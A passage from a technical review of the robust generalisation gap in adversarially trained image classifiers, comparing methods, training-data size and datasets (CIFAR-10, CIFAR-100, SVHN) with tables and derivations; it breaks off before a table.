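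Further experiments suggest that the consistency term narrows the gap and weight averaging does little to narrow it further. The teacher and student ended with almost the same gap, which was far smaller than that of plain adversarial training. Averaging mainly improved test accuracy soon after the learning-rate cut, and the student had nearly caught up with the teacher by the end of training.

When Zhang, Gao and colleagues introduced the extra term from the first epoch instead of the hundredth, the final gap fell from 17.41 to 13.23 points, but accuracy fell too. The best PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 56.25% to 54.43%, and standard accuracy dropped from 83.56% to 79.46%.

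Adding the mean teacher to TRADES also narrowed the gap, though by less, because TRADES already had a smaller gap. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 26.17 to 15.50 points, and the best AutoAttack accuracy rose from 49.57% to 51.16%. An earlier consistency method, which compares adversarial examples made from two augmented versions of the same image, had a smaller gap of 12.25 points with TRADES, but its AutoAttack accuracy was only 49.34%.

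### Adversarial methods in PRBench

*PRBench* provides a comparison by a different group, including the plain adversarial training that is missing from the table of eight methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call the gap the generalisation error. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, they report these results under PGD-20, to which the last column adds the implied training accuracy:

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Training accuracy (%) |
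|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 49.46 | 25.02 | 74.48 |
| MART | 53.84 | 17.40 | 71.24 |
| TRADES | 53.15 | 16.12 | 69.27 |
| Clean logit pairing | 53.34 | 15.32 | 68.66 |
| KL-PGD | 48.43 | 14.57 | 63.00 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 54.08 | 8.44 | 62.52 |

The two logit-pairing methods penalise the squared difference between predictions on the unperturbed and the adversarial image. Both also use the ordinary classification loss, which clean logit pairing applies to the unperturbed image and adversarial logit pairing applies to the adversarial one. KL-PGD trains on adversarial examples with only the ordinary loss, but generates them as TRADES does, by looking for the largest change in prediction.

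MART's gap is 7.62 points smaller than plain adversarial training's. Higher test accuracy accounts for 4.38 of those points and lower training accuracy for 3.24, so reweighting seems to help here. Adversarial logit pairing narrows the gap by 16.58 points, but 11.96 of those come from lower training accuracy, and standard accuracy falls from 83.83% to 73.98%. KL-PGD's gap is 10.45 points smaller than plain adversarial training's, even though its test accuracy is 1.03 points lower.

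Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the large gap of plain adversarial training to the lack of a penalty on changes in prediction. Their upper bound on the gap in loss, like that of Wang, Liu and Gao, has a term that grows with the perturbation radius. They argue that a well-chosen penalty can reduce this term by keeping predictions stable. The results for MART, TRADES and the two pairing methods are consistent with this. But KL-PGD has no penalty and still has a smaller gap than three of those four methods, so how the adversarial examples are generated must matter too.

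### Training on random perturbations

*PRBench* also covers methods that aim for probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. The simplest adds uniform random noise to each training image, within the same kind of ball that limits an attacker's perturbation. It doesn't search for a harmful perturbation, so an epoch took 3 seconds, compared with 30 for plain adversarial training.

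Models withstand random perturbations much more easily than adversarial ones. Suppose the loss changes linearly with an image's 3,072 colour values and is equally sensitive to each. Under random noise, the increases and decreases in loss mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker can make every change raise the loss. The worst perturbation then raises the loss by 96 times the standard deviation of the change in loss caused by uniform noise of the same radius.

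The network trained on uniform noise had an adversarial gap of 0.04 points, but it classified just 0.05% of test images correctly under PGD-20. As with the noise-trained networks of Wang, Webb and Rainforth, the gap is tiny because the network has almost no adversarial robustness.

For images that the networks classified correctly without noise, the adversarially trained network remained correct under 99.63% of random perturbations at a radius of 0.03, compared with 99.12% for the noise-trained network. Adversarial training therefore gave better resistance even to random noise, but its standard accuracy was lower, at 83.83% compared with 94.17%.

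The generalisation error for random perturbations was also smaller after noise training, at 4.83 points compared with 11.40. These errors can't have been calculated over the same images as the percentages above, because adding 11.40 to 99.63% would give a training figure over 100%. They probably include images that the network misclassifies even without noise, in which case they mostly reflect the standard gap.

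A more demanding method draws several random perturbations for each image and trains on the average loss over the worst of them, called the conditional value at risk. The trained network's test accuracy was 33.45% under PGD-20 but 0% under AutoAttack. Its gap under PGD-20 was 1.13 points, so the PGD-20 results alone would wrongly suggest moderate robustness that carries over well to new images.

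## How more training data changes the gap

The methods compared so far mostly used the same 50,000 CIFAR training images. A network that resists attacks on those images but not on new ones may have been trained on too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proposed this explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* and supported it with experiments and a theorem.

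### Experiments with smaller training sets

Schmidt and colleagues first trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 by adversarial training with PGD. Under attack, the network classified almost all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images, which is the 50-point gap that Wang, Webb and Rainforth cite. It still classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so most of the failure was specific to attacks. (The paper gives the 87% as an error rate, evidently by mistake.) On MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial training gave a robust test accuracy of around 90% and a small gap.

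They then varied the number of training images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each training set was a random sample with balanced classes, and each larger set contained all the images in the smaller ones. For SVHN they had over 600,000 images, including the extra digits. They trained networks at several perturbation radii and attacked them all with PGD-20. For each training-set size and test radius, they kept the highest test accuracy any network reached.

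On all three datasets, models needed far more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret, because no method at the time exceeded 50% robust accuracy even against a mild attack.

These experiments support the claim that robustness needs more data, but they don't measure how the gap changes. Schmidt and colleagues plot only test accuracy, and the training radius of the best network may differ between training-set sizes.

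### A model in which robustness needs more data

The theorem concerns artificial data with two classes. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each "image" x is a list of d numbers:

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The list θ is the centre of class +1, and −θ is the centre of class −1. A typical entry of θ has size 1, so θ has Euclidean length about √d, where d is the number of entries. The noise level is σ = c·d^{1/4}, where c is a small constant. For a CIFAR image, d is 3,072 and d^{1/4} is about 7.4. When d is large, the noise in any one entry hides the signal, so a classifier has to combine many entries.

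A simple way to do this is to average the training examples after multiplying each by its label:

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i,\qquad f_w(x)=\mathrm{sign}\,\langle w,x\rangle.$$

The result w is an estimate of θ, with an error of about σ/√n in each entry. The classifier multiplies each entry of a new image by the matching entry of w, adds up the products and uses the sign of the total as the predicted label.

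Without an attack, one training example is enough. The correct class leads by about d on average, because the sum of θ's squared entries is about d. The random part of the total has a standard deviation of about σ²√d, which equals c²d. Both grow in proportion to d, so a small enough c keeps the error below 1% in any high dimension.

An attacker with radius ε can shift every entry by ε in the direction that hurts most, which lowers the lead by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of w. When n is small, most of each entry of w is estimation error, so this sum is roughly dσ/√n. Leaving out constant factors, the lead survives the attack if

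$$\epsilon\,\frac{d\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}<d,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\epsilon^2\sigma^2\propto\epsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

The number of training examples needed grows with dimension because the attacker exploits the errors in all d entries at once. Those errors mostly cancel out on an unaltered image, but under attack they all reduce the lead. Going from 32-by-32 to 64-by-64 colour images would quadruple d and double the number of examples needed. Doubling the radius would quadruple the number of examples.

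Schmidt and colleagues prove that this classifier reaches a robust error of at most 1% once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d, for radii up to 1/4. They also prove that if n is below another constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is essentially chance.

In the proof of this lower bound, the attacker has the same training examples as the learner. The attacker uses them to compute the best estimate of θ, then subtracts it from every image of class +1 and adds it to every image of class −1. Given only the training examples, the two classes then have identical distributions, so no classifier can separate them. The attack is allowed if no entry of the estimate exceeds ε. This condition usually holds when there are few examples, because the estimate is then close to zero. The logarithm appears because the largest of d random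 entries grows slowly with d.

The theorem is about error on new images, but it also implies a large robust gap. When a classifier is trained on a single example, its margin on that example is the sum of the squared entries, about σ²d, and the attack can reduce this by only about εσd. Since σ is larger than ε, robust training accuracy is 100%. If the dimension is high enough that the theorem's lower bound requires more than one training example, expected robust accuracy on new images is at most about 50%. The robust gap is then at least about 50 points, while the standard gap is about one point or less.

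### What the theorem leaves open about real images

The amount of training data needed for robustness depends heavily on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also study a model in which every entry is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each entry to the nearer of those values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one training example is enough even under attack. A similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed for robustness on MNIST, where images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

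Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge two reasons the lower bound might not hold for real images. First, real images may have much less noise relative to the signal than the data in the model. Second, the bound applies to algorithms that must work for most possible values of θ, whereas an image classifier only has to work for patterns that occur in photographs. The design of convolutional networks already reflects some knowledge of these patterns.

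The constants in the theorem also have no counterpart on CIFAR-10, so developers can't use it to calculate how many photographs would be enough. The theorem proves that a shortage of data alone can produce a large robust gap. The direct way to test whether such a shortage explains the 50-point gap on CIFAR-10 is to add images.

### Unlabelled and generated images

Robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses extra unlabelled images. A developer trains a first model on the labelled images, uses its predictions as labels for the extra images, and then runs adversarial training on both sets together. The first model doesn't need to be robust, because it labels only unaltered images, but its mistakes end up in the training data. If it were right 95% of the time, 25,000 of 500,000 extra images would have wrong labels, equal to half the CIFAR-10 training set.

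A developer can also generate the extra images with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images in small steps. It can then turn pure noise into new images that resemble its training data. If the model was trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, its images give the classifier more variety but no new photographs.

The mix of original and generated images determines how often the network trains on each one. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, describe adversarial training with one million generated images. On CIFAR-10, their batches contain seven generated images for every three originals, and training lasts for 800 epochs of 50,000 images, or 40 million images in all. The network therefore trains on each original 240 times and each generated image about 28 times, which gives it many more opportunities to memorise the originals.

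### Which images count as training data

Once a developer adds images, "robust accuracy on the training set" could refer to the original images or to the whole enlarged set. With n originals and m added images, the accuracy on the enlarged set is

$$A_{\text{all}}=\frac{n\,A_{\text{orig}}+m\,A_{\text{added}}}{n+m}.$$

Suppose a network has a robust accuracy of 70% on the 50,000 original training images, 60% on 500,000 added training images and 55% on the test set. Its gap is 15 points if training accuracy is measured only on the original images. If training accuracy is measured on all 550,000 images, it is 60.9%, and the same network's gap is 5.9 points.

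The original images are the better choice for comparing a network with one trained without extra data, because both gaps then use the same two sets of images. They also come from the same source as the test images. Added images may be easier or harder than the test set, and this affects the gap even if the network has memorised nothing. If A_fresh is the accuracy on new images from the same source as the added ones, then

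$$A_{\text{added}}-A_{\text{test}}=(A_{\text{added}}-A_{\text{fresh}})+(A_{\text{fresh}}-A_{\text{test}}).$$

Only the first difference on the right measures how much the network depends on having seen those particular images, while the other measures a difference in difficulty. On SVHN, for example, the extra digits are somewhat easier than the test digits, so counting them would make the gap look larger.

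### Gaps with 500,000 unlabelled or 50,000 generated images

Luo and colleagues repeated their comparison of eight methods with added data. For CIFAR-10 they used either 500,000 unlabelled images, following Carmon and colleagues, or 50,000 images from a diffusion model. For CIFAR-100 they used only generated images. The gaps for the WRN-28-10 network, in percentage points, are:

| Method | CIFAR-10, no added images | CIFAR-10, 500,000 unlabelled | CIFAR-10, 50,000 generated | CIFAR-100, no added images | CIFAR-100, 50,000 generated |
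|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 9.52 | 8.40 | 8.73 | 9.96 | 8.86 |
| AWP | 6.90 | 5.90 | 6.11 | 7.87 | 7.13 |
| FSR | 7.42 | 6.75 | 7.05 | 7.84 | 7.40 |
| CFA | 10.36 | 8.65 | 8.94 | 10.47 | 9.13 |
| UIAT | 7.92 | 9.00 | 9.41 | 11.70 | 14.32 |
| SGLR | 9.38 | 10.80 | 11.25 | 15.67 | 17.05 |
| DHAT | 3.51 | 2.25 | 2.48 | 4.24 | 2.96 |
| HICAT | 2.86 | 1.95 | 2.12 | 3.12 | 2.51 |

Six of the eight gaps shrink in every comparison. HICAT's falls by about a third on CIFAR-10 with unlabelled images, from 2.86 to 1.95 points. UIAT's and SGLR's gaps grow in every comparison, and the largest increase is UIAT's on CIFAR-100, from 11.70 to 14.32 points. Luo and colleagues don't state whether training accuracy includes the added images, so some of these changes may come from measuring it on a different set of images.

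AutoAttack accuracy on test images rose for all eight methods in all three comparisons, even where the gap grew. With unlabelled images on CIFAR-10, it rose from 54.56% to 57.55% for HICAT and from 52.17% to 55.20% for UIAT. These improvements are almost equal, at 2.99 and 3.03 points, although the gap grew for one method and shrank for the other.

The difference must therefore come mainly from training accuracy. If the gaps are AutoAttack gaps, as some of the earlier DHAT figures suggest, HICAT's training accuracy rose by 2.08 points and UIAT's by 4.11. On the same assumption, UIAT gained 4.57 points on training images and 1.95 on test images on CIFAR-100 with generated images. If the gaps are PGD-10 gaps, as Luo and colleagues state, the training and test changes can't be separated, because the results with added data include only AutoAttack test accuracies.

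### Why some gaps grow

Zhang, Weng and colleagues first published the results with generated images for seven of the methods. They think extra data can't help UIAT or SGLR much because both methods rely on misleading clues such as backgrounds.

This could explain why the two gaps stay large, but not why they grow. For the gaps to grow, the added images would have to make the network rely more on clues that work better on training images than on test images. Generated images might do this by repeating details from the originals. However, Zhang, Weng and colleagues also list FSR among the methods that rely on misleading clues, and FSR's gap shrank in all three comparisons.

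The size of the network may matter more. In an ablation on ResNet-18, Zhang, Weng and colleagues report a gap of 3.84 points for a baseline they treat as UIAT. Luo and colleagues report UIAT gaps on ResNet-18 of 3.32 points with added unlabelled images and 3.04 points with added generated images. UIAT's gap therefore seems to shrink on the smaller network, like the others. The WRN-28-10 has more capacity to fit individual images, and UIAT may do less than HICAT to discourage this.

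Longer training could contribute too. If each of the 100 epochs covers every image, adding 50,000 images doubles the weight updates and adding 500,000 multiplies them by eleven. The gap usually widens late in training, so the extra updates could offset the benefit of more data for methods that do little to prevent memorisation. Training on only the original images for the same number of updates would separate the two effects.

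The increase might also come from how training images are counted. UIAT and SGLR both train the network towards its own predictions, which may make it fit typical, easily recognised images especially well. If many of the added images are easy in this way and count as training data, training accuracy would rise without any more memorisation of the original images. Publishing separate accuracies for the original and added images would show whether this explains the increase.

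UIAT's increase of 2.62 points on CIFAR-100 is about four standard errors, even without the extra precision of a paired comparison, so chance in the test images is unlikely to explain it. The increase of 1.08 points on CIFAR-10 with unlabelled images is less certain, and neither figure comes with repeated training runs.

The gaps with generated images are suspiciously regular, as are the AutoAttack accuracies from the same runs. For six methods on CIFAR-10, the WRN-28-10 gap is within 0.02 points of three times the ResNet-18 gap. MART's gaps, for example, are 8.73 and 2.91 points, and CFA's are 8.94 and 2.98. The two exceptions are UIAT and SGLR, the methods whose gaps grow. Until another group repeats these runs, the increases are weak evidence that added data can widen the gap.

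### Larger numbers of generated images

Luo and colleagues also trained HICAT with different numbers of generated images, again for 100 epochs. On a WRN-28-10, AutoAttack test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily:

| Generated images | AutoAttack test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.56 | 2.86 |
| 5,000 | 55.38 | not reported |
| 50,000 | 58.11 | 2.12 |
| 100,000 | 59.96 | not reported |
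| 200,000 | 61.32 | not reported |

Test accuracy rose by 3.55 points between 0 and 50,000 generated images, while the gap narrowed by only 0.74 points. If both figures are for AutoAttack, training accuracy rose by 2.81 points. Test accuracy rose by another 3.21 points between 50,000 and 200,000 images, but without training accuracies we can't tell whether the gap kept shrinking. Luo and colleagues also list test accuracies, but not training accuracies, for earlier runs by other groups with 1 million and 100 million generated images.

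## How the gap differs between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

If a shortage of training images causes the robust generalisation gap, the gap should be largest on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, and smallest on SVHN, which has more training images than either CIFAR dataset. Published results mostly fit the prediction for CIFAR-100 but conflict for SVHN. One study found that the gap on SVHN was about half as large as on CIFAR-10, and another found that it was larger than on CIFAR-10.

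### Comparing datasets within one study

Gaps from different papers do not reliably rank datasets, because the reported values vary widely even for a single dataset. For plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gap is 25.02 points in *PRBench*, 42.05 in the mean-teacher experiments and 52.1 in Stutz and colleagues' experiments. The attacks, schedules and rules for choosing a checkpoint differ between papers.

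The SVHN gap in the mean-teacher experiments was 48.59 points. That is nearly twice the CIFAR-10 gap in *PRBench* but slightly smaller than the one from Stutz and colleagues, so whether SVHN seems to have the larger gap depends on which study is used for CIFAR-10. Comparing the datasets within one study avoids most of this problem, although researchers often change the training settings along with the dataset.

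### SVHN and CIFAR-10

A detailed but older comparison comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They trained a 40-layer wide residual network on each dataset at a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, and measured the gap with PGD-10. Besides plain adversarial training, they used TRADES, whose loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

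The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far a perturbation can move the prediction for that image, whether or not the original prediction is correct. A larger weight β puts more emphasis on stable predictions. Their version of robust self-training used only labelled images and added the ordinary loss to a weighted adversarial loss.

They also trained each network with dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step. The network then can't depend on one particular combination of values, which makes memorising individual images harder. At test time it uses all of them. The dropout rate, the share set to zero, was 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. The gaps in percentage points were:

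| Method | SVHN, no dropout | CIFAR-10, no dropout | SVHN, dropout 0.5 | CIFAR-10, dropout 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 25.74 | 49.94 | 6.48 | 44.05 |
| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 36.02 | 43.54 | 11.30 | 33.07 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 33.33 | 47.67 | 7.91 | 35.03 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 23.88 | 42.65 | 5.97 | 26.49 |

SVHN has the smaller gap in every row, with and without dropout. Each figure comes from a single run, but differences of 7 to 38 points are far too large to be due to chance in the selection of test images.

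Only the columns without dropout are useful for comparing the datasets. In the dropout columns, the SVHN networks had a much higher rate, so the difference between 6.48 and 44.05 points reflects both the dataset and the dropout rate.

Without dropout, the gap for plain adversarial training is 24.20 points smaller on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Higher robust test accuracy on SVHN (54.17% compared with 43.51%) accounts for 10.66 of those points, and lower robust training accuracy (79.91% compared with 93.45%) accounts for the other 13.54. For TRADES with a weight of 6, the gap is 18.77 points smaller on SVHN, and higher test accuracy and lower training accuracy contribute almost equally.

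With plain adversarial training, dropout narrowed the gap by 19.26 points on SVHN and 5.89 points on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose by 3.73 points on SVHN but fell slightly on CIFAR-10. Dropout raised test accuracy more with TRADES at a weight of 6, by 5.12 points on SVHN and 3.74 on CIFAR-10. TRADES with dropout was the most robust combination in the table on both datasets.

Yang and colleagues changed several other settings between the two datasets:

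| Setting | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 73,257 | 50,000 |
| Epochs | 60 | 120 |
| Epochs after the first learning-rate cut | 30 | 80 |
| Starting learning rate, adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Starting learning rate, robust self-training | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Starting learning rate, TRADES | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random crops and flips | Not stated | Yes |

Training length is probably the most serious of these differences. The gap tends to grow after the first learning-rate cut, and the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 80 epochs after that cut, compared with 30 for the SVHN networks. Crops and flips should have the opposite effect, since augmentation usually narrows the gap.

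The learning rate can't fully explain the smaller gaps on SVHN. Plain adversarial training, which started at a rate ten times lower on SVHN, had the largest difference in gap. But TRADES and robust self-training started at the same rate on both datasets, and their gaps were still 7.52 to 18.77 points smaller on SVHN.

By contrast, in the mean-teacher experiments of Zhang, Gao and colleagues, the final gap for plain adversarial training was 6.54 points larger on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Their SVHN network probably fitted its training images much more closely than that of Yang and colleagues, which reached a training accuracy of only about 80%. If the first network's test accuracy had fallen by 6.6 points after its best checkpoint, as in the SVHN run of Rice and colleagues, its training accuracy would have been about 96%. The smaller SVHN gap in Yang and colleagues' table may therefore be due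 as much to incomplete fitting as to the images themselves.

Few measurements of the gap cover SVHN. RobustBench has no SVHN leaderboard, and Luo and colleagues leave the dataset out of their main comparison. SVHN's position relative to CIFAR-10 will remain uncertain until someone publishes training and test accuracies on all three datasets with matched settings.

### CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10

CIFAR-100 is easier to compare with CIFAR-10 than SVHN is, because both CIFAR datasets have 50,000 training images and researchers usually use the same training settings for both. All eight methods that Luo and colleagues compared on a WRN-28-10 have a larger gap on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The smallest increase is 0.11 points, for CFA (10.36 to 10.47), and the largest is 6.29 points, for SGLR (9.38 to 15.67). UIAT's gap grows by 3.78 points, and the other five gaps grow by less than one point each.

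Most of these increases could be due to chance. With 10,000 test images for each dataset, the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so only the increases for UIAT and SGLR are clearly larger than chance would explain. The agreement between all eight methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all evaluated on the same two test sets. If the CIFAR-100 test images happened to be slightly harder than average, all eight gaps would rise together.

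The results with 50,000 generated images show nearly the same pattern. Across eight methods and two networks, 15 of the 16 gaps are larger on CIFAR-100. The exception is MART on a ResNet-18, at 2.91 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.88 on CIFAR-100. (These are the runs with suspiciously regular figures, so they add little independent support.)

In the mean-teacher experiments, the gap for plain adversarial training was 27 points larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The gap was also larger on CIFAR-100 in the other study, but by much less. This is probably because the networks in the mean-teacher study fitted their training images much more closely, and close fitting widens the gap more on a dataset where test accuracy is low.

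### Room for a gap and relative loss

Robust training accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the gap can't exceed 100 minus robust test accuracy. CFA's PGD-10 test accuracy is 57.87% on CIFAR-10 and 33.10% on CIFAR-100. Its gap is therefore at most 42.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 66.90 points on CIFAR-100.

A network's robust generalisation gap can't exceed its robust test error, and the two are equal when the network has memorised its training set. Ranking datasets by the gaps of such networks is therefore the same as ranking them by test error. The mean-teacher study's CIFAR-100 baseline has a gap of 69.05 points, which is possible only if robust test accuracy is below 31%. An ordinary robust CIFAR-10 network scores well above that, so it couldn't have such a large gap even if it memorised its whole training set.

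A relative measure can take the different accuracies into account. The relative loss is the share of training robustness that the network loses on new images:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{test}}}{A_{\text{train}}}.$$

Another option is to divide the gap by its upper limit, 100 minus test accuracy. This gives the share of the test error that goes beyond the error rate on the training images. For three of the methods, if the published gaps are PGD-10 gaps, the measures are:

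| Method | Dataset | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative loss (%) | Gap as a share of test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | CIFAR-10 | 68.23 | 57.87 | 10.36 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| CFA | CIFAR-100 | 43.57 | 33.10 | 10.47 | 24.0 | 15.7 |
| SGLR | CIFAR-10 | 66.91 | 57.53 | 9.38 | 14.0 | 22.1 |
| SGLR | CIFAR-100 | 49.10 | 33.43 | 15.67 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| HICAT | CIFAR-10 | 64.73 | 61.87 | 2.86 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
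| HICAT | CIFAR-100 | 40.41 | 37.29 | 3.12 | 7.7 | 5.0 |

CFA's gap is almost the same in points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it is 15.2% of robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 24.0% on CIFAR-100. Across all eight methods, this relative gap is between 1.6 and 2.3 times as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. It is also larger on CIFAR-100 for every method if the gaps were measured with AutoAttack, so the doubt about which attack was used doesn't affect this conclusion.

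As a share of test error, the gap is smaller on CIFAR-100 for seven of the eight methods, with SGLR as the exception. Under attack, CFA's network misclassifies 66.90% of CIFAR-100 test images and 56.43% of the training images. Most of its test error therefore comes from failing to learn the task robustly during training. Closing the gap without improving training accuracy would still leave more than half the test images misclassified.

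Each of the three measures suits a different purpose. The relative loss can be misleading when training accuracy is very low. For example, a network that resists attacks on 2% of training images and 1% of test images has a relative loss of 50% but a gap of only one percentage point.

In the results of Yang and colleagues, the gap is smaller on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 whichever measure is used. With plain adversarial training and no dropout, the relative loss is 32.2% on SVHN and 53.4% on CIFAR-10, and the gap is 56.2% of the test error on SVHN and 88.4% on CIFAR-10. The smaller gap on SVHN is therefore not just a result of its lower test error, which limits how large the gap can be.

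### Curvature and gradient noise on the three datasets

In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang looked for a difference between the datasets in the training process. They trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, for 200 epochs on each dataset and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. At each epoch they estimated two properties of the adversarial loss on the training images.

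- **Curvature** is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. They looked for the 20 directions of strongest curvature by starting from a trial direction and repeatedly multiplying it by the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which turns it towards the sharpest direction.
- **Gradient noise** is how much the gradient along those directions varies from one batch of images to another. They measured it over 128 batches.

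Both were much larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and robust test performance fell more late in training. On SVHN, both were smaller, and the curves changed more smoothly after each learning-rate cut.

Xu and Zhang connect these measurements to robustness through an upper bound on the expected adversarial loss. Because training uses random batches, the weights fluctuate around an average position. The bound includes half the sum, over all directions, of the curvature λ times the variance σ² of that fluctuation. When the fluctuations have settled down, they derive

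$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma_i}{2-\frac{\eta}{1+\kappa}\lambda_i},$$

where η is the learning rate, γ is the gradient noise and κ is the momentum, which sets how much of the previous update carries over to the next. Cutting the learning rate immediately shrinks this product. Further training then increases curvature and noise, and the product grows again. On CIFAR-10, the leading curvature values grew about fourfold between the two cuts and the noise about doubled, while robust test accuracy fell.

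In the formula, gradient noise has a more direct effect than curvature. With their momentum of 0.9, the product is close to 5ηγ when ηλ is small, so the curvature almost cancels out. Curvature matters mainly when λ approaches the stability limit of 2(1 + κ)/η, beyond which the fluctuations would no longer settle.

One proposed explanation for the differences between datasets is the margin, or how far the training images lie from the decision boundary. CIFAR-100 requires finer distinctions, so more of its images stay close to the boundary. The attack can therefore still find perturbations that change the loss sharply, even late in training, which keeps curvature high and makes the gradients vary more between batches. SVHN is easier for the same network, so more of its images lie far from the boundary.

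This is plausible, but they don't plot margins. CIFAR-100 may also have higher curvature and noise partly because its loss is on a larger scale. A network that gives every class equal probability has a cross-entropy of 4.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on CIFAR-10. They show accuracies only as curves, so their results don't supply the missing table of gaps for the three datasets.

The SVHN run also used a lower starting learning rate, 0.01 compared with 0.1 for the CIFAR datasets. This raises the stability limit from 38 to 380, so the limit can't explain why SVHN had lower curvature. But the lower rate does make the product in the formula ten times smaller at the same level of noise, as long as the curvature is well below the limit.

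The attack on SVHN also took steps of 1/255, half the size used on CIFAR. If a colour value starts 8/255 below the original, ten steps of 1/255 can raise it to only 2/255 above the original, while ten steps of 2/255 can reach the upper limit of 8/255 above. The attack on SVHN may therefore have been somewhat weaker, which could also have made training smoother.

### Separating the possible causes

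Several differences between the datasets could explain their gaps, but most of them occur together.

The **learning rate** is confounded with the dataset in most SVHN comparisons because researchers often choose a lower starting rate for SVHN, as Rice and colleagues did. It can't explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the results of Luo and colleagues or Xu and Zhang, who used the same rate for both. To compare SVHN with CIFAR-10 fairly, researchers would need to train networks on each dataset at several rates and compare those with similar robust training accuracy.

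SVHN and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so the number of classes can't explain any difference between their gaps. On CIFAR-100, a model under attack has to score the correct class above 99 others instead of nine. This makes errors more likely on both training and test images, so it could widen or narrow the gap.

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 can't separate the effect of the number of images per class from the effect of the number of classes, because both datasets have the same total number of training images. A theorem by Schmidt and colleagues supports a role for sample size, but only in an artificial model.

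Some indirect evidence suggests that the number of training images per class matters. Luo and colleagues added 50,000 generated images to CIFAR-100, giving it about 1,000 training images per class, still far fewer than the 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The added images brought the CIFAR-100 gaps of five of the eight methods below their gaps on the original CIFAR-10. MART's CIFAR-100 gap, for example, fell from 9.96 to 8.86 points, compared with 9.52 on the original CIFAR-10.

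A cleaner test would compare two training sets of ten classes and 5,000 images each, one with 500 images from each CIFAR-10 class and the other with all 500 training images from each of ten CIFAR-100 classes. Similar gaps would suggest that sample size or the number of classes is the main cause of the difference between the full datasets. If the CIFAR-100 subset still had a larger gap, image content would have to matter.

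CIFAR-100 has many closely related classes, and telling a maple from an oak may depend on details that a small perturbation can hide. To isolate the effect of class similarity, an experimenter could compare ten CIFAR-100 classes from two superclasses with ten from ten different superclasses, keeping the number of images the same.

Distance in pixel values is a poor measure of how similar classes are. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between training images with different labels. In the maximum norm, it was 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and 0.094 on SVHN, after they removed three problematic SVHN images. SVHN's classes are closer by this measure, yet its robust generalisation gap was smaller in the same study. The minimum also depends on a single pair of images, so it is a weak guide to the distance between typical pairs.

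The distances show that overlapping classes don't force a large gap on either dataset, because both are more than twice the perturbation radius of 0.031. If every image is at least 2r from every image of another class, an image perturbed by less than r is still closer to its original position than to any other class. A classifier that knew where all the images of each class lay could therefore resist every such perturbation by picking the nearest class.

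Yang and colleagues checked that a real network could represent such a classifier by also training it on the test images. It then classified 99.90% of SVHN images and 99.99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. These figures don't measure generalisation, because the network had information about the test images that ordinary training doesn't provide, but they show that it had enough capacity to be robust on those images.

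A network can memorise a wrong training label, which raises training accuracy without helping on new images. Yang and colleagues found an SVHN training image that appears twice, once labelled "1" and once "5", and another that is clearly mislabelled. But their search found only images that are unusually close to another class, so it doesn't estimate the overall error rate.

The direct effect of label noise is limited, however. If 2% of the labels are wrong in both the training and test sets, and the network memorises every wrong training label but predicts the true class for new images, those labels add about 2 points to the gap. Human accuracy of 98.0% on SVHN suggests that roughly 2% of its labels are wrong or unreadable. Label noise could explain more of the gap than this only if it also made the network less robust on correctly labelled images.

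## What the size of the gap says about test robustness

A smaller gap doesn't guarantee that a classifier will resist attacks on new images, which is what its users need. Whether the gap helps to rank networks depends on which networks are being compared.

### One training method on four architectures

Luo and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with each of their eight methods. MART, the method that gives difficult images more weight, produced these results:

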